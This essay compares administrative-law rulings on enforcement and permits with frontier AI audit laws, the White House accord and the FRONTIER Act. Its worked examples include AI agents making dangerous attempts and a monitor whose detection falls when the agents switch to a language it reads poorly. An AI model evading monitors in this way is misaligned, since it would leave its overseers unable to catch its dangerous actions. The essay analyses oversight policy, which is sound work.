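Planning law let a landowner who received an enforcement notice appeal to the Secretary of State on the ground that the steps it demanded went further than their purpose required. Peter Wicks was rebuilding a storm-damaged storehouse in Margate when the council decided that he was putting up a different building and needed planning permission. In March 1990 it served a notice telling him to remove everything above 2.5 metres, because one wall now overshadowed his neighbours' gardens. Wicks appealed on the ground that this went too far, and on three other grounds. The appeal suspended the notice until an inspector rejected all four in May 1991.

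### Outsiders who want a stronger order

People outside the company are more likely to complain that an order is too weak. In January 1982 the NRC fined Boston Edison, which ran the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, $550,000 after two and a half years of management breakdowns. The company had, for example, reported that it had corrected errors in safety systems when it had not. The NRC also amended the company's licence to require a plan for reviewing and improving its management, with help from an independent organisation. Boston Edison did not contest the order.

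Francis Bellotti, the state's attorney general, asked to take part so he could address whether the plant should keep running, whether the plan was adequate, what improvements the plant needed, and whether the company was carrying them out properly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone "whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" is entitled to a hearing. The NRC replied that this proceeding concerned only whether its order should stand. Bellotti did not oppose the order, so by the NRC's definition the proceeding did not affect him.

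A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Bork (1983), in *Bellotti v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote for the majority that the NRC had to be able to define its own proceedings, or intervenors could turn each one into an almost endless investigation. He added that the rule excludes people only when the NRC is making a plant safer. If it proposes to relax a licence, the relaxation becomes the subject of the proceeding, and neighbours can oppose it. He also expected that if every safety order led to a wide-ranging hearing, the NRC would settle more matters informally and the public would see less.

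Judge Wright, dissenting, thought this put form before substance, since once the company accepted the order, nobody else could question it, however serious the problems behind it. He quoted NRC commissioner Bradford, who had called such hearings "a sham" because only someone arguing that an order went too far had a meaningful right to one. Wright would have let the NRC confine the hearing to the problems that had prompted the order.

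I think Wright was correct about part of Bellotti's request. Whether Pilgrim should run at all was a question about the licence, and the NRC had grounds for refusing to reopen it in an enforcement case. But the NRC also excluded the questions of whether the plan would fix the breakdowns and whether the company was following it, and neither of those challenges the licence. Its rule therefore did more to keep hearings short than to protect a settled approval. Bork's concern about length still has some force, since even Wright expected a "very involved" proceeding at Pilgrim.

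Bork answered that Bellotti could petition the NRC under section 2.206 to change the licence. According to the Department of Justice (1983), the NRC official who receives such a petition must open a proceeding or explain the refusal within a reasonable time. The NRC had read the rule as requiring it to act on a substantial health or safety issue. The official need not hold a hearing, and may rely on the company's own comments about the facts.

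Disagreement with an approval is not enough for such a petition. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982), as summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter, the campaigners argued that nobody could evacuate the area around the Seabrook plant in an emergency. The court let the NRC refuse a hearing on revoking the construction permit because the company had not violated the permit and building the plant did not itself threaten the public.

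Bork also relied on the courts to overturn arbitrary refusals, but that protection soon weakened. In 1985 the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. ELR's *Lorion v. NRC* (1986) summarises a case about an embrittled reactor vessel in Florida, in which the court left open whether that presumption covered these petitions and found that the NRC had acted within its discretion anyway. A Massachusetts campaign group then asked the NRC to order Boston Edison to show why Pilgrim should not stay closed. The NRC refused, and in 1988 a federal appeals court, in a decision written by Judge Bownes, held that it could not review the refusal. *Bellotti* had left outsiders without a hearing at the same plant five years earlier.

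### Companies that say the requirement was wrong

A company facing punishment has a stronger claim to be heard than a bystander. English courts have had to decide when a defendant can answer a criminal charge by arguing that the requirement was unlawful.

Wicks did not take the building down after losing his appeal, and the council prosecuted him. He wanted to tell the jury that the council had acted in bad faith and from improper motives when it issued the notice. The trial judge would not allow it, so Wicks pleaded guilty and appealed against that ruling.

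The House of Lords upheld the conviction. In Lord Hoffmann's view, the offence was to disobey a notice that met the Act's formal requirements and that no court had quashed. Wicks could have asked the High Court to quash it but had not, so the council's motives were irrelevant at his trial. Hoffmann doubted that lay magistrates could keep a dispute about lawfulness from turning into "a reassessment of the planning merits". He also thought a challenge at the trial came too late, because the council had only four years from the building work to issue a notice and could not have served another if Wicks had won in the Court of Appeal in April 1995.

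*Boddington v. British Transport Police* (Irvine, Browne-Wilkinson and colleagues, 1998), by contrast, held that a defendant could challenge the validity of a rule at his trial for breaking it. Peter Boddington smoked on a train to Brighton on 5 November 1994, after the operator had banned smoking in every carriage, and a magistrate fined him £10. He argued that the power to regulate smoking on trains did not extend to banning it altogether. Lord Irvine reasoned that courts presume a public body's rule to be lawful, but that once a defendant proves otherwise, the rule has never had legal effect and nobody can be guilty of breaking it. Boddington still lost, because the Lords decided that the power covered a complete ban.

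Irvine distinguished the cases because the council had addressed its notice to Wicks personally, and the planning Act had given him a clear chance to challenge it before he risked prosecution. The smoking ban applied to everyone, and a passenger might first learn of it on the train. Boddington himself had known about the ban since early 1993, but he had never received a notice with a right of appeal.

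If the one-hour rule is a condition of the imagined AI developer's own approval, the developer is in Wicks's position. It should challenge the condition on receiving it, and comply in the meantime unless the law suspends the condition. If the rule were in a general regulation for all developers, *Boddington* suggests that the developer could wait and challenge it when prosecuted, though a court would still have to check whether the particular statute allowed that.

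The *Wicks* rule puts a burden on people with good grounds for complaint. *Collateral challenge and enforcement notices* (1997), published before the Lords gave judgment, objected that the Court of Appeal's version of the rule would often force developers into expensive High Court litigation to avoid a conviction. It added that strict limits on that procedure might shut some developers out. Hoffmann expected little hardship, because the ordinary appeal already covered every aspect of the merits. For a safety approval, that answer holds only if the company had a comparable appeal.

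Neither case helps a developer who thinks a one-hour requirement is needlessly strict. Wicks and Boddington both argued that a public body had acted unlawfully, but a requirement can be stricter than necessary and still be lawful. A developer who objects on that ground has to apply for an amendment. Britain's offshore rules come closest to an exception, because they give a defence to a company that had no time to revise a procedure that was bad for safety.

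### Whether an operating permit can reopen a construction permit

In US air pollution law, courts disagree about whether an agency deciding on a later permit may re-examine an earlier permit decision. Owners need a state-issued construction permit before they build or modify a factory or power plant. A project that will add a lot of pollution needs "major" review, which can require the best available pollution controls and is far more demanding than "minor" review. The plant also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. This permit lists all the plant's obligations in one document and must be renewed every five years.

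The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must object to an operating permit that leaves out any "applicable requirement", and anyone can petition it to do so. The dispute is over whether that phrase means the construction permit the plant has or the one it should have had. In the early 1990s the EPA said that operating permits should copy construction permits without further review. In 1997 it began to ask whether a plant had obtained the right kind of construction permit. It returned to its first view in 2017, in an order about the Hunter coal plant in Utah, which limited reviewers to a strict compliance check of whether the operating permit had "accurately incorporated" the earlier terms.

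Utah decided in the 1990s that changes to the Hunter plant needed only minor review, and nobody challenged the decision then. PacifiCorp, the owner, applied to renew the plant's operating permit in 2001. Utah took about 14 years to act, and acted only after the Sierra Club, an environmental group, went to court. The group then petitioned the EPA to object to the permit, arguing that the changes should have had major review. The EPA refused without deciding whether they should have.

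In July 2020 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, ruled for the Sierra Club in *Sierra Club v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Bacharach, 2020). The court started from the EPA's own regulation, which defines applicable requirements as "all" of 13 listed items. The first is any requirement in the state's federally approved clean air plan, and the second is any term of a construction permit. The EPA argued that the specific second item narrowed the general first one. The court answered that the second item adds to the list without narrowing the first. Utah's plan requires major review for projects above the thresholds, so that requirement applies in the operating permit process whatever the construction permit contains.

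In August 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reached the opposite result over an ExxonMobil plant in Baytown. Two environmental groups said the plant's expansion should have had major review. Duncan (2020), in *Environmental Integrity Project v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, found the EPA's reading of the Act persuasive. Congress added Title V to put existing obligations in one place, generally without creating new ones. The EPA argued that objectors should use the procedures for construction permits or the separate enforcement powers. The Act's timetable fits that reading, since the EPA has only 45 days to object to a proposed operating permit.

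The rulings conflict less directly than their results suggest. The EPA asked the Tenth Circuit to defer to its reading of the regulation, but in the Fifth Circuit it relied on the statute, and that court expressed no view on how much deference the EPA's reading of the regulation deserved. I find the Tenth Circuit's argument about the regulation's wording hard to answer.

The EPA's approach makes good sense as a way to run a permit system at Baytown, where the objectors had argued their case at a hearing before two administrative law judges, lost, and not appealed to the Texas courts. At Hunter, the same approach would have carried an unexamined decision from the 1990s into every renewal.

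PacifiCorp complained that the Sierra Club had waited about 20 years. But the company was never completely protected, because the EPA maintained that it could still sue over the lack of major review. Under the EPA's view, a company could rely on its construction permit when it renewed its operating permit, but not if the government sued it.

The Sierra Club (2020) pointed out that the EPA had used the Hunter order to change its practice across the country, so the ruling mattered well beyond one plant. On remand, the EPA denied the group's petitions but reopened the permit for cause (EPA, *Order Denying Petitions for Objection to Permits and Reopening Permit for Cause*, 2021). It used its own power to change an approval instead of making the objection the Sierra Club had asked for.

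In January 2024 the EPA proposed to settle the question by rewriting the regulation. Under the proposal, a construction permit would fix the requirements for the operating permit if the state had issued it under approved rules and the public had been given notice and a chance to comment and go to court. Baytown would probably qualify. A plant that had skipped those steps could still have its requirements challenged at the operating permit stage. This seems a better rule than either court could have made, because protection would depend on whether people had a fair chance to object the first time. The EPA had not made the proposal final when the administration changed in January 2025, so the old wording and the disagreement between the courts remained.

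### Stopping a dangerous system that complies

None of these remedies applies to the rusting air tank, because its owner has kept every commitment in the safety case. The inspector can act on the tank only under a power that does not depend on a breach.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets inspectors serve two kinds of notice. Under section 21, an inspector who believes that someone is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for putting things right. Under section 22, an inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, even if no one has broken the law. A prohibition notice can take effect at once, so the inspector could stop the owner from running the tank the same afternoon. The owner could not defeat the notice by arguing that an official had approved 8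 bar. The approval would still stand, but the owner would commit a crime by using the tank before removing the danger.

The inspector is judging the risk here, but the Act limits this power to risks of serious injury and lets the owner appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

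The NRC used a similar power after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which severely damaged one of the plant's two reactors. The other was already shut for refuelling. According to Stapleton, a federal appeals judge, the NRC ordered in July, with immediate effect, that it stay shut until the commissioners had held a public hearing and found reasonable assurance that it could run safely. Meeting that condition required a fresh judgement of the risk, and the reactor did not restart until October 1985. The NRC had good reason to look again at the sister reactor after the worst accident in the industry's history, but an order with no fixed end can cost an innocent company more than any fine.

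Inspectors who act quickly will sometimes be wrong, so it matters what evidence the company can use on appeal. In April 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea. They decided that corrosion had weakened the stairways and gratings leading to the helicopter deck so much that someone might fall through, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metal tested, and by July the results showed that all of it met the British Standard for strength. The inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what an inspector knew, or should have known, when serving the notice. The English Court of Appeal had taken that view in 2015.

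In *Chevron North Sea Ltd v HM Inspector of Health and Safety* (2018), the UK Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of a notice served on Chevron. The tribunal had to decide whether there was a risk when the inspector served the notice, and it could use any relevant evidence, including tests done later. Cancelling the notice did not imply that the inspector had acted unreasonably. The ruling also did not weaken inspectors' power to act in an emergency, because the notice had bound Chevron from the moment it arrived.

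Suppose the air tank's owner has the steel measured two weeks after the notice, and it is thick enough everywhere. The tribunal should cancel the notice, even though the inspector was right to act on visible rust. If the owner has instead welded in a new plate, the tank may now be safe to use, but measuring the new plate would not win the appeal, because it doesn't show how thick the wall was on the day of the notice.

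## Frontier AI frameworks and who has approved them

The imagined AI developer in the examples so far had an approver who accepted a limit of 0.02 serious incidents a year and could reconsider it if an auditor raised a concern. Most real developers of frontier AI have no such approver. Three American states have passed laws that require them to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, but the developers decide what goes into it. Under a bill in Congress, licensed outsiders would judge whether the framework is good enough.

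### Three things an audit can find out

An outside auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework (a compliance audit), whether its safeguards work as the developer intended (a controls audit), or whether safeguards that work as intended keep the risk low enough (a sufficiency audit). A developer can pass one of these and fail another. If the imagined developer's framework requires staff training, a monitor and the one-hour review, but sets no detection rate for the monitor, the developer could pass a compliance audit and still fail a sufficiency audit because the monitor misses too much.

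| What happens | Compliance audit | Controls audit | Sufficiency audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff miss a required course, but their reviews are as good as before | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The agents switch to a programming language that the monitor reads badly, and its detection rate falls from 95 to 60 per cent | Pass | Fail | Fail: 0.08 incidents a year |
| Everything works as designed, but the agents make six dangerous attempts a year instead of two | Pass | Pass | Fail: 0.03 incidents a year |

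Only the sufficiency audit uses the limit of 0.02, so it cannot start until somebody has chosen a limit. If the auditor chooses it, the audit is a merits review. The other two audits work without a limit, but the public then cannot learn from their results how much risk the developer is taking.

### Laws that hold developers to their own words

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must describe, for example, its thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and its safeguards for models that cross them.

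California's legislators chose the topics a framework must cover and let the company decide how to address them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the bill, states that their purpose is "more transparency" and that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risk. No official has to accept a framework before it takes effect.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The risk of fines gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to review 95 per cent of alerts within an hour can break that promise in any bad month, but if it promises only "appropriate" review, a violation is very hard to prove.

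New York's amended RAISE Act has the same basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state requires an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories have to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's risk management criteria, but the Office can receive a framework without approving it. A developer has an approval to rely on only if the Office decides that the developer's framework meets the criteria and records that decision.

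### What an Illinois auditor has to decide

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside audit to the California model. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a guide to the Act on Mondaq (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit covers section 10, which contains the duty to follow the framework.

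The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. This is mainly a compliance audit, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The auditor must still use some judgement to decide which lapses matter, because compliance need only be substantial.

The Act also requires the auditor's report to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. This audit of management controls would probably not reveal that a monitor misses 40 per cent of dangerous attempts, unless the developer had promised a detection rate in its framework.

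Section 10 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Because the audit covers the whole section, an auditor arguably has to check such statements. To check a claim that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, the auditor would have to look at the evidence about biological weapons. The auditor would have to decide whether the claim was false, but not how much help a model may safely give. The Act also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

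To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials unredacted, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer can also choose a different auditor the following year if it dislikes the current one.

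Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must explain why. The state agency and the attorney general can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version with those redactions. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, may therefore have to decide whether to sue using a copy that the developer has redacted.

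According to the guide on Mondaq, the penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Publishing a report that shows a breach might cost the company more than the fine.

### A requirement that its author can rewrite

Under the Illinois Act, an AI developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone to accept the justification. By contrast, the owner of the air tank cannot raise the approved pressure from 8 bar to 9 by editing the safety case. When Southern's wall at Vogtle was built with a bulge, the company had to persuade the NRC to relax the criterion.

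Suppose the imagined developer's staff reviewed only 88 per cent of alerts within the hour in the first three months of 2028. On 1 April the company replaces the one-hour rule with a promise to review alerts "promptly", and it publishes the change on 30 April. The auditor finds that the developer did not meet the requirement up to March, but cannot determine whether it did from April onwards, because nobody has defined "promptly". In 2029 the share reviewed within an hour falls to 80 per cent, but the auditor reports no breach because the framework no longer has a one-hour limit, so the company's record improves even though its reviews have become slower.

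If a company changes its framework during the audit period, the auditor can limit the effect by listing every change and reporting the results against both the old and new wording, though the Act does not require this. The auditor cannot record a breach of a rule that the company has withdrawn, for the same reason that an offshore platform inspector cannot enforce a safety case that has been replaced.

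A company still needs to be able to change its framework. A rule written for last year's models may be useless for this year's, and Illinois requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that discovers a better safeguard should not have to wait for approval from an official who knows less about it. But a company can use the same procedure to drop a safeguard because it is expensive.

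This weakens the usual reasons for keeping auditors away from the risk judgement. The tank's owner could object to a second opinion because an official had already accepted the risk and the owner had spent money relying on that decision. An AI developer has only its own decision to rely on. If Illinois later required two reviewers for every alert, the developer could not argue, as Exelon did, that the regulator had approved its arrangements and then changed its mind. The accountability argument fails too, because there is no official who signed the framework and can answer for it. An auditor may still have other good reasons to check only compliance.

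Anthropic changed its safety framework in February 2026 without needing any outside body to accept its reasons. Version 3.0 dropped an unconditional promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable. Anthropic limits its annual outside review to procedure, but a reviewer with a wider brief could have held a decision made in January to that promise. By March the reviewer could not have done so, even if the model and its dangers were exactly the same. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since a developer that stops alone does not stop its rivals.

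### How little there is to comply with

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, shows how far these frameworks are from an approved safety case. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent.

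The scores for risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, are the most relevant to an auditor. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining one. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measure, so an auditor checking whether a company had stayed within its limit would have to decide what the limit was. The researchers also found companies reserving the right to act "as appropriate" on decisions as important as pausing development. Some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear explanation.

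Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, yet an outside auditor who visits once a year depends on someone inside the company having checked the records between visits. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The researchers scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company whose framework contains few commitments may still have excellent safeguards. But a compliance audit can only test what the document contains, so a low score does predict that such an audit could find little. Cohere's framework has the fewest commitments, so it would be among the easiest to comply with.

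### California's rules for the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two new laws regulating AI auditors. A guide on Mondaq (2026) describes AB 1405 as a compulsory register and SB 813 as a voluntary system of government credentials. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not assess their own earlier work, or assign to the audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. In each report, the auditor must describe the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Checking whether the company followed those standards is a compliance audit, since the company wrote them.

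Under SB 813, auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations by showing that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable measures. This sounds closer to a sufficiency audit, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. In a lawsuit over harm from a company's AI model, the fact that the company had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

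It is unclear how much weight a court would give that fact. A clean report on a framework that promised very little would be poor evidence that the company took care, but a jury might still be impressed that a government-credentialed organisation had audited the company. Courts would do better to ask what the auditor compared the company against.

On 18 September the governor ordered faster implementation. State officials have until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether these organisations should work inside AI companies and verify their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The governor also asked for advice on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Depending on what the experts recommend, "verify" could mean checking that a company followed its framework or judging whether the framework is good enough.

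### The White House accord and controls that work "as intended"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models with "robust internal controls" and to have an internal team check that these work. It also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to give a board committee oversight of the results. The auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

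That describes a controls audit. It would catch the fault that a compliance audit missed in the second row of the table above, because the monitor was meant to detect 95 per cent of attempts and now detects 60 per cent. It would not catch the problem in the third row, where the monitor works as intended but the agents have become more dangerous.

The auditor needs to know how well the developer intended each control to perform. If the monitor's design document says the monitor should catch 95 per cent of a fixed set of simulated attempts, the auditor can rerun the test. If the only recorded intention is "to catch dangerous actions", the auditor has to decide how many missed actions are too many, which turns a controls audit into a sufficiency audit. The dispute about Byron and Braidwood also depended on how broadly people described a standard. A developer could avoid the problem by writing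 down the intended performance of each control before the audit begins, as nuclear companies do in their acceptance criteria.

One promise in the accord needs no such document. The companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would violate that promise, whatever an auditor had concluded about the controls.

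Nobody can enforce the accord directly. The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, auditor qualifications, test methods or duty to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two auditors could use different tests on the same monitor and both claim to have met the accord's requirements.

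The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly approves of the accord because companies can adapt their controls and choose their own auditors. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. But it asks who decides whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit means that the government will leave the company alone. The accord leaves both questions open. The president signed it without committing his administration to any particular level of risk, so a company with a perfect audit could still face a lawsuit over the same controls.

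The government has separately worked on a framework for vetting frontier models before release, which might have made it the missing approver. But Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know its contents. A company could perhaps rely on an approval under secret criteria, but outsiders could not tell what the government had accepted, and an independent auditor could not check whether the facts behind the approval were still true.

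### The FRONTIER Act and judging whether safeguards are enough

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a sufficiency audit. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. The bill provides for two separate audits.

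| | Compliance audit (section 4) | Independent verification (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
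| What they judge | Whether the developer substantially followed its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit is slightly narrower than the one in Illinois because it covers only the framework, not the developer's other legal duties. Both laws also require the report to assess internal controls.

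Section 5 is a merits review because the verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

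This test gives a different answer from a fixed limit. Suppose the imagined developer's model brings benefits worth $500 million a year, and each serious incident would destroy $2 billion of property. Benefits exceed expected harm as long as there are fewer than

500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25

incidents a year, or one every four years. The imagined approver's limit of 0.02 was more than 12 times stricter. If a verifier values the benefits at $1 billion instead, the ceiling doubles to 0.5, although the safeguards are exactly the same.

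A verifier could avoid the worst of this by demanding a wide margin, which the word "ensure" in the definition would support. The bill does not require verifiers to count everything in money, but it does not specify how to compare a new medicine with 50 deaths, or whether it matters that the people who benefit from the model may not be the ones it harms. It sets no fixed ceiling on risk, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shortens the test to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", which sounds like one.

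Three parties would share the risk judgement. Congress would decide how to compare benefits with risks. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. The verifier would then apply its plan to a particular company. No official would approve an individual framework, only the method for judging frameworks.

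The verifier's conclusion is not final. If new information, new capabilities or a material change to a model shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to report it to the government and the developer. The six dangerous attempts would justify such a report. Section 5 also does not bind the verifier to its previous view at the next six-monthly assessment, so it can change its mind on the same evidence. A developer would therefore have much less to rely on than a nuclear licensee does. That seems reasonable for models that change every few months, but a developer might have to redesign its safeguards to satisfy the verifier in January and again in July.

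The developer has 14 days to answer each report, saying what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Section 5 does not itself require the developer to carry out a recommendation, and leaves the question of when corrective action becomes compulsory to regulations. If those regulations were weak, a developer could reply on time that it disagreed and face no penalty under the section.

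The government could act before any breach if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The owners of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had neither a time limit nor stated conditions for reopening, and the reactor stayed shut for more than six years.

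### Whether compliance-only audits are worth having

The main argument for limiting auditors to checking compliance is that they have no authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear in return for better software. That is a political question, and neither the auditor nor the company that hires and pays it is elected. Under Illinois's approach, the auditor reports whether the company met its own commitments, and legislators and the public can decide whether those commitments are adequate.

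Compliance findings are also easier to check. Two auditors who read the same 59 records should reach the same answer about the one-hour rule, but their estimates of an AI model's benefits could differ by a factor of ten. An outsider could not easily tell which estimate was wrong, or whether one auditor had been generous to a client. The scoring study suggests that risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that people are still developing, so a sufficiency audit today would rely heavily on the auditor's judgement.

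King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues for going further and prefers the FRONTIER Act because licensed verifiers would assess whether a framework is adequate if followed properly. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill combines a single public standard with competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News, but has not endorsed the whole bill.

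In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares licensed verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency would not give the top rating. The agencies had little reason to resist, because any penalty would come years later and would not threaten their survival. Scholl expects verifiers to do the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as they can. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods.

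Scholl was criticising an earlier proposal that developers could opt into, and the FRONTIER Act addresses part of his objection. Verifiers would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a company could not hide a bad one. Officials could order another assessment to check the findings, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and section 5 does not stop it from choosing a more lenient one next time. The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence, which might happen only after the harm.

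Compliance-only audits are less open to this kind of shopping because they leave less room for a generous opinion. But a developer that follows a weak framework can hire the strictest auditor and still get a clean report, whereas a bank with bad loans had to find an agency willing to call them good. The summary on the developer's website will be accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the company's models are safe.

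That is a reason to add a sufficiency audit while keeping the compliance audit. Even if a verifier judges a framework adequate "when followed", somebody still has to check whether the company follows it. The FRONTIER Act would provide for both audits at the largest developers. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would face only the compliance audit, however dangerous its models were. The bill would also bar states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers for catastrophic risk, so Illinois could not add a sufficiency audit for such companies.
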